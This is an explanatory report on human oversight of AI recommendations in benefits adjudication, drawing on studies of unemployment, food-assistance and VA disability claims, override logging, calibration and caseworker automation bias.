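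The time savings are uncertain too. A department spokesperson later said the review takes 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The simplest decisions take about 10 minutes to write without AI, so the tool may save no time on those. Long cases offer the largest savings, but a quick review would also miss the most in those cases.

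Accounts conflict on how far the tool has progressed. In May 2025, Route Fifty described it as already in use. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award application, claims that the tool reduced decision times by up to 75 percent but gives no accuracy figures. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the tool, and that the department was still testing it on old appeals and would introduce it in the coming weeks. The claim of faster decisions is therefore weak evidence of how the tool performs in routine use.

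In the tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems. The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, and the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At 90 percent, a referee who signed every draft would issue a wrong decision in one appeal out of ten.

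Those errors would matter more than earlier ones because claimants appeal to have wrong decisions corrected. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the official in a welfare hearing must decide on the evidence presented there. A referee who mostly edits a draft could stop doing this without noticing. State Senator Skip Daly raised a similar objection, warning that people get used to such a tool and then "get comfortable with it".

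### Scores and confidence levels

A confidence level should help a caseworker decide which recommendations to examine more closely. For example, she can give more attention to one marked 60 percent certain than to one marked 99 percent. This works only if the numbers are calibrated, meaning that about 60 in 100 of the recommendations marked 60 percent turn out to be right. Afane and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to be overconfident, so an agency should test the tool's calibration on its own claims before showing caseworkers the numbers.

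Even a calibrated confidence score can mislead a caseworker. Suppose that 90 of every 100 workers with a file like the Colorado one objected to the pay cut, and that all 90 are eligible. A tool that displayed "eligible, 90 percent" would be perfectly calibrated. The caseworker would still have no evidence that this worker objected, and if caseworkers approved every such claim, the other ten workers would receive money they might later have to repay. As Afane and colleagues point out, calibration concerns how sure a model should be given the available information, but an adjudicator first has to ask whether there is enough information to decide.

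Risk scores raise a different problem, because a caseworker can easily mistake a ranking for a probability. In the earlier example of changes to veterans' bank details, most of the flagged changes would be honest even if the model rarely made a mistake. An investigator who saw "high risk" would probably not guess that, so it would be more useful to tell her how many of the last hundred flagged cases proved fraudulent.

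The court assistant showed no confidence level, and its users still caught most of its mistakes. A confidence level might have helped them, but an agency can reasonably leave it out until a test shows that it improves decisions.

### A list of missing facts

The remaining option is to have the tool identify what the file lacks. Afane and colleagues at Stanford studied whether language models can do this for unemployment claims. Colorado's Department of Labor and Employment gave them access to the training materials that teach its adjudicators when they have enough information to decide.

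The researchers used these materials to write 250 questions, some about the law in general and others about particular claims. They supplied every fact needed for an answer in 44 percent of the questions. In the other 56 percent, they withheld one to four critical facts, so the correct response was that the case was inconclusive. This let them test separately whether a model could decide a complete case and whether it could recognize an incomplete one.

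Researchers tested four AI platforms: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM. Each received the same Colorado statutes, regulations and guidance. With an ordinary prompt, the platforms did well on complete cases but, on average, correctly declined to decide only 15 percent of incomplete ones. The researchers then gave three of them a stronger prompt, which told them to check each statutory requirement and answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing.

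| System | Complete cases, ordinary prompt | Incomplete cases, ordinary prompt | Complete cases, stronger prompt | Incomplete cases, stronger prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |

Cases with a single missing fact were especially hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM recognized only 7 percent of them. Sonnet's errors also often went against claimants. It answered "ineligible" in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

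The 15 percent figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. The ordinary prompt asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention that the model could decline to give one, so the models were partly following the prompt. Still, a busy adjudicator might well write a prompt like that.

The stronger prompt helped with incomplete cases, but it made GPT 5.2 withhold decisions in many cases that it could have decided. This is probably because adjudication guides list many considerations, only some of which apply to a given claim, and a model told to look for missing facts can treat every unmentioned consideration as a gap. The model also has to work out in a single pass which facts matter, whether the file contains them and what conclusion follows. Sonnet improved on both incomplete and decidable cases, so the tradeoff is not universal, but it still missed more than half of the incomplete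 ones.

The researchers' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), splits this work into steps. The software first retrieves the relevant law and guidance. One model call turns these into a checklist of requirements, without assessing the claim. A second compares each item with the facts and marks it as satisfied or unaddressed. If an item is unaddressed, this call judges whether the gap is critical or the item does not apply. A third call reviews both results and can overturn them. The system makes a determination only if no critical gap remains, and otherwise lists the facts it needs.

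The paper defines the information gap, G, as the set of legal requirements that the facts in the file do not satisfy:

G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by facts F in q}

Here q is the description of the claim, F is the set of facts extracted from it, and R is the set of requirements that the law and guidance impose. The system should decide only when G is empty. The rest of the paper makes clear that a gap is a requirement on which the file lacks adequate information. If the worker in the Colorado example had told the employer that the new wage was fine, that statement would count against the claim, but it would not be a gap. Read literally, the formula would also count as a gap any requirement that the claimant has clearly failed, so the system could never deny a claim.

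SPEC, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right on 89 percent of complete cases and the same share of incomplete ones. The separate review seems to matter, because when the researchers merged it with the fact-checking step, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70 percent.

Afane and colleagues suggest that SPEC's advantage would be even larger in practice, because adjudicators in a Colorado trial sought more facts in 87 percent of claims. That is true compared with a model that rarely defers, but if 87 percent of cases were incomplete, GPT 5.2 with the stronger prompt would be right about 87 percent of the time, only two points behind SPEC. A program that answered "more facts needed" to every claim would also score 87 percent without ever paying anyone. An agency should therefore report accuracy on complete and incomplete files separately.

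The study tested models, not caseworkers on the job, so it doesn't show whether a list of missing facts leads to better decisions. The cases were also tidier than real ones. The researchers made them incomplete by removing facts, whereas a real file may contain a vague statement from the worker and a contradictory one from the employer.

### Two screens for the pay-cut claim

Applying SPEC's definition by hand to the pay-cut claim reveals at least one gap, since the file doesn't record whether the worker objected. Under the guidance, adjudicators should also consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, and whether similar workers accepted the cut. The file includes neither fact, so these may be gaps too, although an adjudicator could decide that a wage so far below the local rate is unreasonable regardless.

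Suppose the first screen shows "eligible". The caseworker can agree or disagree, but nothing she sees gives her a reason to disagree. If the claimant never objected, the agency pays benefits that it may later try to recover. Showing "ineligible" would be just as premature, and a claimant who did object could be left without an income.

The second screen shows that the file does not yet support a decision. It displays the old and new wages and the local rate, each linked to its source, and lists two open questions: whether the worker objected before leaving, and whether the employer cut other people's pay. The caseworker therefore knows to call the worker and the employer. She can also judge whether a question is worth asking without redoing the whole analysis. She might reason that quitting within a week is a clear enough objection, and override the list.

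A mistake on the second screen usually does less harm, but an unnecessary question can still delay payment to someone who has no wages coming in. Omitting a necessary question is more serious, because the caseworker may take a short or empty list as a sign that everything else is in order. SPEC failed to recognize about one in nine incomplete cases. The screen should therefore show every legal requirement, including those the tool has marked as satisfied, with the evidence for each. The caseworker can then see when the tool has marked "objected to the cut" as satisfied based only on a resignation date.

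## How are accept, review and override actions designed and logged?

A caseworker can accept the recommendation, override it, or look for more evidence before deciding. The software makes some of these choices quicker than others, and what it records determines whether anyone can later tell if the caseworker chose well.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on how these actions are designed and logged. It covers the rules-based warnings and calculators that VA raters use when they set a disability rating, not machine learning, so its error rates don't carry over to AI recommendations. The weaknesses it found in override reasons, logs and reviews probably apply to AI too, because they don't depend on the type of software.

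### Five kinds of override

Raters set ratings in the Veterans Benefits Management System for Rating. It displays a warning when an entry seems to conflict with a rule, and its calculators propose ratings and dates. Raters can override a warning or a calculated result, but they must justify doing so. The inspector general looked at five kinds of override.

A re-examination warning appears when a rater schedules a new medical examination where federal regulations limit re-examinations. A pyramiding warning appears when a rater seems to be rating the same disability under two diagnostic codes, which would make the VA pay twice for the same symptoms. A housebound warning prompts the rater to consider an additional entitlement for veterans who have one disability rated at 100 percent and others that independently reach at least 60 percent.

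The other two kinds involve calculators. The evaluation builder turns medical details into a diagnostic code and a percentage, and the effective date builder suggests the date entitlement begins.

| Override | What the rater must enter | Estimated number, April to September 2024 | Number sampled | Estimated share unwarranted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-examination | A reason from a list | 660 | 137 | 73% |
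| Pyramiding | Free text | 25,900 | 61 | 18% |
| Housebound | A reason from a list | 11,400 | 10 | None found |
| Evaluation builder | A reason from a list and free text | 12,600 | 24 | None found |
| Effective date builder | An override rule from a list and free text | 160 | 12 | None found |

The inspector general called an override warranted if it followed regulation, policy or procedure. An unwarranted override is therefore close to a mistaken override.

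### What the sample showed

The reviewers drew a random sample of 298 overrides, excluded 54 that they could not match to a finished rating decision, and assessed the remaining 244. These represented about 50,800 overrides over the six months.

They estimated that 9,900 of the 26,600 re-examination and pyramiding overrides, or 37 percent, were unwarranted or badly justified. In about 5,200 of these, the rater should not have overridden the software. In the other 4,700, the override was right but the justification was inadequate.

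Nearly all of the estimate of 9,900 comes from the 61 pyramiding overrides in the sample, 22 of which had a fault. More than half of the sampled overrides concerned re-examinations, which are rare and so add little to the estimate. The 90 percent confidence interval is about 7,200 to 12,500.

In one re-examination case, a veteran was entitled to a temporary 100 percent rating for six months, followed by a 10 percent rating. The rater mistakenly overrode the warning, scheduled an unnecessary examination and left the 100 percent rating in place. The VA overpaid the veteran by about $16,000 and spent another $490 on the examination. In a pyramiding case, a rater used the same foot pain to support ratings for both flat feet and plantar fasciitis, which led to an overpayment of about $3,700.

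The 12 unwarranted overrides in the sample cost about $67,200. FedScoop's *VA OIG* called this a small fraction of the $152.5 billion that the VA paid disabled veterans in fiscal year 2024. But the $67,200 is the actual cost of only those 12 overrides, and the inspector general did not project it to the other 50,000 or so. Comparing it with a full year's spending therefore probably understates the cost of mistaken overrides. These overrides can also distress veterans, since the VA has acknowledged that some dread re-examinations, which can be invasive or make them relive traumatic events.

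If the review is right about all five kinds, raters were justified in about nine out of ten overrides. That reflects fairly well on the raters but less well on the software, which they had to correct or bypass about 45,600 times in six months. Many of these cases were pyramiding warnings. Raters rightly dismissed four or five of these warnings for every one they wrongly dismissed. Seeing that many irrelevant warnings may lead raters to dismiss them by habit, including the correct ones.

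### Lists and free text

The five kinds of override in the table involve different legal questions, which probably explains more of the difference in faults than the way reasons are requested. The two calculators require both a listed reason and free text, and had no faults in 36 sampled overrides. Housebound overrides also had no faults, though they require only a listed reason. Re-examination overrides have that same requirement and had the most faults.

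However, the types of fault differ in a way that is consistent with the form's design. When a re-examination override was faulty, the decision was nearly always wrong. Half of the faulty pyramiding overrides were correct decisions with inadequate explanations, and pyramiding is the only kind of override that relies on free text alone. Raters will often write too little when given an empty box and no instructions.

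An agency can count the reasons chosen from a list, but only if each item identifies a distinct cause. "Does not match the evidence" could cover a misread scan, a missing document or an outdated rule, and each of those has a different remedy. A better list would include items such as "the tool misread a document", "the tool missed a document", "the rule is out of date" and "the claimant supplied a new fact". The first two should go to whoever maintains the document software and the third to the people who write the rules. The fourth may need no repair.

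Free text is still necessary because no list covers every case and a code can't show whether the rater understood the rule. One sentence citing the evidence should usually be enough. For a pyramiding override, the rater would name the separate symptom that supports each rating. The rater in the foot-pain case would have had trouble writing that sentence and might have noticed the mistake while trying.

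### Were all the other overrides right?

The inspector general concluded that all 24,100 overrides of the other three kinds were warranted, because all 46 in the sample were. But the subsamples for the three kinds were small, at 10, 24 and 12 overrides. If a quarter of all housebound overrides had been unwarranted, a random sample of 10 would still have contained none of them about 6 percent of the time. If 10 percent of evaluation-builder overrides had been unwarranted, a random sample of 24 would have missed them all about 8 percent of the time. The results therefore support the conclusion that mistakes were uncommon, but not that there were none.

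In fiscal year 2025, the VA's Compensation Service, which sets policy for disability claims, reviewed overrides with a focus on the evaluation builder and found that only about 64 percent were accurate. At that rate, the chance that 24 randomly chosen overrides would all be accurate is about one in 45,000. Chance can't explain the gap between the two reviews, so they must have judged different overrides or used different standards.

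The VA's reviewers were stricter than the inspector general about one kind of override but more lenient about those involving re-examinations, so general strictness at the VA doesn't seem to explain the difference. For re-examinations, the Compensation Service found 56 percent of overrides accurate in fiscal year 2024, while the inspector general considered only about 27 percent warranted.

Several differences could have contributed. The Compensation Service examined re-examination overrides at the offices it visited, which may not be typical. Its evaluation-builder review took place in a later year. The inspector general excluded overrides that were not in the final decision, and a reviewer who included them might have counted them as inaccurate. "Accurate" could also refer to the final rating, the stated reason or the decision to override, and a rater can get one of these right and another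 wrong.

Settling whether overrides are correct matters most for the evaluation builder, of the three tools, because it proposes the percentage that largely determines a veteran's payment. Both teams could independently judge the same 50 overrides and compare answers. Until they do, the 64 percent figure is a good enough reason not to treat those 12,600 overrides as correct.

### Why nobody was checking

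The VA requires a justification for every override, but it had never published an explanation of what a justification should contain. When the inspector general asked for a definition, the Compensation Service answered that a justification should explain how the action "has a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis", which is nearly circular. All 31 staff members who discussed the matter with the reviewers agreed that guidance would help.

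This weakens the review's finding of 4,700 inadequate justifications. The inspector general judged the raters' explanations by a definition the raters had never seen, so the inadequate ones reflect the missing guidance as much as careless work. The finding of 5,200 unwarranted overrides is firmer because regulations on re-examinations and pyramiding already existed.

In January 2018, the VA also made the quality teams in its regional offices responsible for reviewing overrides. The teams were to decide whether each override was warranted, give the rater feedback and follow up on corrections. The VA removed the procedures for these reviews in February 2019 and the duty itself in July 2020.

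The VA stopped reviewing overrides because reviewers were spending time on cases in which nothing had gone wrong. When the Compensation Service compiled lists of overrides for the teams, it found that most were correct and that raters had reversed some of them before finishing the decision. The inspector general's team also had to discard overrides that never reached a final decision, an estimated 5,400 of the 56,100 in the log. Filtering the list and checking a sample would have been better than abandoning the reviews.

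The software kept adding overrides to a queue after the duty to review them ended. All four offices that the inspector general visited had reviews pending from 2017 or 2018, and one had more than 15,000. Several quality reviewers could not open the queue, and some staff did not know it existed. Those who could open it had to page through it without a good filter. Compensation Service staff could not see it at all.

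Managers had a separate dashboard, but it could report on only 90 days at a time. It counted reversed overrides as real ones, and it didn't show whether anyone had reviewed an override.

The VA accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations in April 2026. It promised guidance on justifications by July 31, 2026, and individual feedback to raters through a restored review process by the end of the year. It set deadlines of January 31, 2027, for removing or improving the queue and March 31, 2027, for a plan to monitor whether the reviews work.

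The VA is also replacing the dashboard. It developed a new one in February 2026 and was still testing it, with a target date of December 31. The VA said the new dashboard would have more accurate data and give a national view. The inspector general had not examined it when the review appeared, and the web page for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* listed all five recommendations as open. It is too early to assume that the new dashboard solves the problem of reversed overrides.

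### A minimum record

These failures suggest what an agency needs to store about each recommendation. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire about automated decision systems, asks about audit trails, the reasons the system produces and ways to challenge a decision. A useful audit trail for benefits claims needs at least ten fields.

The record starts with the version of the tool and its rules. Without this version information, nobody can reproduce last year's recommendation after an update or find the other claims a defective rule affected. The record then lists the inputs, because a correct rule gives a wrong answer when the software misreads a document. The log can store a reference to the document and page instead of another copy of someone's medical records, if the agency keeps the version of the document the tool read.

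The log needs separate fields for what the tool produced and what the caseworker was shown, because she may see only part of the output. For example, the tool might find a contradictory document and list it on a tab that she never opens. If the agency stores only the full output, it could wrongly conclude that she saw the document and ignored it.

The action field should record every step in order, including documents opened and overrides reversed. Deleting a reversed override would hide the caseworker's doubts. The log should also mark which action stood when she issued the decision, because counting a reversed override as an override would repeat the VA's mistake.

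After the reason and the time, the record lists the final decision with the amount paid, the finding of any quality review, and the outcome of any appeal. Agencies often keep these results in other systems, so every record needs a claim number that links them. The results can arrive months later, so the agency has to keep the record long enough to add them, even if the legal minimum is shorter.

In the Colorado pay-cut claim, suppose the tool recommends "eligible" because it has treated the worker's resignation as proof that he objected to the cut. The caseworker doubts this and phones the employer, who says the worker accepted the new wage. The caseworker then denies the claim. The worker appeals and produces a text message in which he objected two days before he quit.

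| Field | Entry for this hypothetical claim |
| --- | --- |
| Tool and rule version | Claim assistant 3.2, with the rules on quitting dated January 5 |
| Inputs | Claim form, employer's pay notice, resignation email |
| Recommendation | Eligible; cut unreasonable; worker objected |
| What was displayed | The verdict, before she opened the file; a link from "worker objected" to the resignation email |
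| Action | Opened the email and the pay notice; phoned the employer; overrode |
| Reason | "New fact from outside the file": employer says that the worker accepted the new wage |
| Time | Opened at 10:02 on March 9; overrode at 10:31 |
| Final decision | Ineligible, March 9; nothing paid |
| Review | Not selected |
| Appeal result | Reversed on April 20; the text message shows an objection before he quit |

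If the agency had stored only the recommendation and the appeal result, it would conclude that the tool was right and the caseworker wrong. That is correct about the outcome, and the override counts as a mistake. The other fields show that the tool reached the right answer without evidence of an earlier objection, and that the caseworker was right to doubt it but heard only the employer's side.

The agency should therefore stop the tool from treating a resignation as an objection and tell caseworkers to contact the worker before relying on the employer's account.

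Logging an action need not take much of the caseworker's time, because the software can fill in almost everything except the reason. The log also gives the agency a detailed account of how each employee spends the day. Staff may reasonably worry about that, so the agency should tell them in advance who can see the log and what managers may use it for.

### Why the log must include accepted recommendations

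The inspector general could judge the VA's overrides because the software had logged them, but nobody could use that log to find wrong recommendations that raters had accepted. An agency that logs only overrides can end up rewarding the wrong people. For example, imagine two offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | North office | South office |
| --- | --- | --- |
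| Corrective overrides | 40 | 20 |
| Mistaken overrides | 10 | 0 |
| Share of overrides that were warranted | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions issued | 70 | 80 |

The North office issued fewer wrong decisions than the South office because its caseworkers caught twice as many of the tool's mistakes. But a manager who sees only the override log will praise the South office, because every override there was right. The manager could discover North's better result only by having someone re-examine a sample of the accepted recommendations, so the agency has to record those too.

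Raters may have accepted many wrong dates from the VA's effective date builder, and a log of overrides can't rule that out. The inspector general had reported in April 2025 that the tool produced inaccurate dates, yet raters overrode it only about 160 times in six months. All 12 of the overrides in the sample were right. The low number of overrides could also mean that few raters use the tool, or that it is wrong only in rare cases.

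Similar gaps affect the dispute over Automated Decision Support, the VA's evidence-gathering tool. The VA tracks failures to gather evidence only when a veteran appeals, as KSL reported, so it doesn't count errors in claims that nobody appeals. If the VA recorded what the tool retrieved, what the rater opened and what a later reviewer found missing, it could begin to separate the tool's errors from the staff's.

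Pyramiding also turned up in a separate review of painful scar ratings decided between June 2024 and May 2025. About 38 percent of those decisions had at least one error, according to Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026). A reviewer who finds a duplicate rating in a finished decision needs to know whether the warning appeared, because the remedy is training or feedback if the rater dismissed it and a software correction if it never appeared.

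The VA objected that only seven of the 60 errors in the scar review had led to improper payments. That is a reasonable point about how serious the errors were, and it is one reason to log the amount paid along with the decision, so that an agency can distinguish errors that changed a payment from those that left a field blank.

### A signature at 4.7 minutes per claim

Many agencies require a second person to approve certain decisions. Approval can catch mistakes only if that person looks at the evidence. A case at the VA's Philadelphia office shows how badly the approval step can fail, although it concerned the final sign-off on claims rather than overrides.

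After a rater decides a VA claim, a senior employee usually has to authorize the decision before the VA pays. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) found that one such employee in Philadelphia authorized about 85,300 claims in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, spending an average of 4.7 minutes on each, compared with a national average of about 21 minutes for the others. The review followed a tip that the employee was approving claims "blindly".

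The inspector general's team checked 32 of the roughly 15,600 decisions the employee authorized in the first half of 2024. It found at least one error in 27 of them and estimated that the six months of authorizations led to at least $2.2 million in improper payments. Many of the errors were procedural and did not affect benefits, but others were serious. In one case, the VA never decided a veteran's claim for sleep apnea, an omission the employee could have noticed by opening the application.

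Managers had known about the speed for years. A district director wrote in October 2023 that it was "not physically possible" to authorize so many claims and do the job properly. The office then limited the employee to eight to ten claims an hour. That still allowed only six to eight minutes for each claim, and the employee sometimes exceeded the limit. The VA later confirmed in two analyses that the volume was abnormal, but neither analysis covered which documents the employee had opened.

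The inspector general found that the employee opened about 17,700 documents during those six months. Of these, 91 percent were the raters' own written decisions, and only 28 were claim applications. For about 300 claims, the employee opened no documents.

Timing data alone was open to other explanations. The office's executive director argued that the employee handled simple claims, that a supervisor had already screened them, and that the employee reviewed them in pairs before authorizing both. The list of opened documents was much harder to explain away. It shows when a caseworker cannot have checked an application because they never opened it, although it doesn't show whether they read the files they did open.

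For the same reason, a button marked "reviewed" adds little. Each of those 85,300 authorizations already implied that the employee had reviewed the claim.

### Quotas, extra clicks and blame

The Philadelphia office had a strong reason to tolerate the employee. The VA rates the directors of its regional offices partly on how many claims their offices complete, and sometimes ties bonuses to that number. In fiscal year 2023, the employee's work amounted to 56 percent of the office's completion goal. When the executive director warned of the risk, the manager in charge said necessity outweighed it.

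Quality checks did little to counter this pressure. Specialists reviewed about three of the employee's cases a month, less than 1 percent of the total, and the employee met the accuracy standard in all three years.

Caseworkers who use AI recommendations could face the same pressure in a milder form. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly instead of examining it. Their general framework for human oversight also lists effort and cost among the factors that determine whether intervening is feasible.

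The extra time needed to override recommendations can add up quickly. Suppose a caseworker has to finish 20 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, but overriding it requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval, which together take 12 minutes. Two overrides would then take as long as she has for a whole claim. If she is already behind and unsure whether a recommendation is wrong, she has a good reason to accept it without checking.

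The VA is under considerable pressure, with more than 72,000 claims pending for over 125 days in late May 2026, according to FedScoop. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to AI in public benefits, that agencies must give reviewers the time and support to analyze and overturn AI decisions. For a caseworker with a quota, that has to include credit for the extra time, because otherwise the time she spends checking AI decisions would count against her performance rating.

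The written reason for an override is an agency's best information about why the tool fails. To save time, the agency would do better to shorten the task than to drop the reason, for instance by filling in the document reference when the caseworker clicks on a passage. It could also ask for a reason when caseworkers accept certain recommendations, such as denials. A single sentence naming the evidence for the denial would make accepting take about as long as overriding, and the agency could include it in the letter to the claimant. If the agency asks for this sentence on every routine claim, however, caseworkers will soon start pasting in the same one.

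A third option on the screen, "ask for more facts", would also help. A caseworker who can choose only "accept" or "override" has to decide before she knows the answer, as in the pay-cut claim. If she asks for more facts, the agency should not count the waiting time against her.

Fear of blame can also make staff more careful. In Philadelphia, the supervisor who screened claims said that other senior staff checked them again anyway. They were responsible for everything they signed, and they knew they could not use the screening as an excuse if a quality reviewer found an error.

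The effect would probably reverse if an agency counted a mistaken override as the caseworker's error but a wrong recommendation she accepted as the tool's. Accepting would then be the safe choice for her even when she had doubts. The simplest remedy is to judge both decisions by whether the evidence she had, or should have obtained, supported them. By that standard, the caseworker in the pay-cut example made a real but ordinary mistake when she did not call the worker, and the agency should not mark her down for questioning the tool.

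Supervisor approval is the hardest of these measures to judge. It might have stopped some of the VA's unwarranted re-examination overrides, most of which broke a fairly clear rule. But if only overrides need approval, supervisors will never see the wrong recommendations that caseworkers accept, and caseworkers will learn that disagreeing with the tool means having to discuss it with their supervisor. Adding a second person can also weaken the first one's sense of responsibility. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers.

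It seems sensible to require advance approval only for overrides that would be expensive or harmful if wrong, such as denying a claim the tool would have granted, and to check a sample of all other decisions afterwards. This would still tilt decisions slightly toward the option that needs no approval, which in this example is granting the claim. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research does not establish which kind of oversight suits benefits work. An agency could test this by requiring approval in half of its teams, chosen at random, for a few months. It would then re-examine a sample of accepted and overridden recommendations from both halves, and compare how many wrong decisions each half had issued and how long claimants had waited.

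## Do caseworkers notice when a recommendation is wrong?

A caseworker with the time and authority to override a recommendation still has to recognize when she should. It is hard to measure how often caseworkers catch wrong recommendations (the detection rate) on live claims, because someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong. Researchers have therefore mostly used test questions or old claims to study benefits staff. The best evidence from live cases comes from child-protection screening, which is a different kind of decision.

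### Food-assistance questions in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles responded to a chatbot's suggestions. They are outreach staff who advise people applying for food assistance but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status.

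A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a suggested answer to each one. The researchers had language models generate answers in advance, and food-assistance experts helped them select the most helpful correct answer and the most plausible wrong answer, if there was one. They varied how many of the 45 suggestions were wrong, from none to 21, so the simulated chatbot's accuracy ranged from 100 percent to 53 percent.

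Caseworkers who saw no chatbot suggestions answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. Their accuracy rose to 57 percent with the worst chatbots (53 to 73 percent accurate), 73 percent with the mid-range ones (80 to 93 percent) and 76 percent with the best (96 percent or more). Even a poor chatbot helped on average, partly because the questions were hard. The researchers had based them on errors that government reviewers find in real food-assistance cases.

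The averages don't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. At least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion on 35 of the questions, which allows a direct comparison.

| Questions | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
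| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, from 75 to 30 percent. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a fall of about two-thirds, although it is closer to three-fifths. The result is based on only four questions. The researchers classified questions as easy if the control group had done well on them, so a question could count as easy partly because the group got lucky. This probably exaggerates the fall a little, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points.

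The table also shows how accurate a chatbot must be to avoid doing more harm than good. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by 45. A chatbot would therefore have to be right about four times in five to leave caseworkers as accurate as they were without it. On hard questions, being right one time in six would be enough, because caseworkers answered few of those correctly on their own.

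A caseworker does not always know whether a question is unusual or routine, so an agency would have difficulty responding to this result by having staff use a chatbot for unusual questions and rely on their own knowledge for routine ones.

### Trusting too much and too little

The same caseworkers also ignored many correct suggestions. Those with the best chatbots would have scored at least 96 percent by copying every suggestion, but they averaged 76 percent. On hard questions, they got only 65 percent right even when every suggestion they saw was correct. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

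Under-reliance and automation bias sound like opposite problems, but one habit could produce both. Suppose that caseworkers adopted 54 percent of the suggestions, regardless of whether they were right, and answered the other questions as they would have without help. On the 35 questions in the table, unaided caseworkers were right 38 percent of the time, so the expected results would be:

With a correct suggestion: 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.38) = 71 percent

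With a wrong suggestion: 0.46 × 0.38 = 17 percent

The actual results were 73 and 19 percent. The same assumption also predicts every result for easy, medium and hard questions to within five percentage points.

Caseworkers did about as well as people who could not tell a good suggestion from a bad one, though they were surely not choosing at random. In the same experiment, there was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate caseworkers thought the chatbot was and how accurate it actually was. They also agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones.

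If that is right, encouraging staff to trust the tool would make them accept more wrong suggestions along with the correct ones. This would improve accuracy only on questions the chatbot gets right more often than the caseworker does. A tool from Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the experiment, answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 percent when it had to answer in its own words. The 76 percent is far better than the caseworkers' overall 49 percent, but about the same as their 75 percent on the easy questions.

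There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to a benefits agency. Government eligibility workers have more training in food assistance and cover fewer programs than the caseworkers in the study, so they would probably recognize more of the wrong answers. The caseworkers said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. The researchers also asked them not to use Google or other tools, whereas an eligibility worker on the job could look up the rule.

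The test may also have made mistakes harder to catch because the researchers deliberately chose plausible ones. On the other hand, real caseworkers have to write their own questions to the chatbot and interpret long answers. About 37 percent of the participants failed an attention check, as a tired caseworker might, but the results were similar when those participants were excluded.

### Colorado's unemployment trial

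For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labor department on a tool that drafts follow-up questions for workers and employers. The Colorado trial used real but old unemployment claims, and its participants were adjudicators who decide such claims.

The tool first uses a language model to read the worker's claim and the employer's response and suggest topics to pursue, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator selects topics and can add her own instructions. A second model then drafts the questions, which she can edit, delete or add to before sending. Both models were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model that Colorado could run on its own secure systems, and the team had trained them on questions written by experienced adjudicators.

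Eight adjudicators drafted questions for a sample of 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. They alternated weekly between working with and without the tool, in random starting order. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts.

Six reviewers, most of them from the department's quality team, then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. They saw the two kinds of draft from the trial, the questions the department had originally sent, and some questions the models had written with no human editing.

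| Comparison | What the reviewers preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Adjudicator with the tool, against adjudicator alone | No clear difference (p = 0.37) |
| Unedited model draft, against the original questions | Model draft 54%, original 31% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator alone in the trial, against the original questions | Trial draft 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) |
| Adjudicator with the tool, against unedited model draft | Adjudicator with the tool (p < 0.001) |

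The tool did not save a meaningful amount of time either. Adjudicators were four seconds faster with it on average, which could easily be chance. They asked slightly more questions with it, 4.3 instead of 3.8, but followed up on claims just as often as they did without it.

If the department had tested the models only against its own past work, it would probably have concluded that they were an improvement. The evidence for that conclusion would have been weak, since it came from 90 comparisons and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. A more serious problem is that adjudicators without AI help also beat the original questions, and by a wider margin than the models did (third row of the table).

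Something about the trial must have improved their work. Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The department chose the eight adjudicators, who may have been more skilled than the average person who wrote the original questions. They had no backlog and saw the relevant information on one screen. They also knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful. The comparison with unaided adjudicators in the same trial can separate the tool's effect from these explanations, which a comparison with past work can't do.

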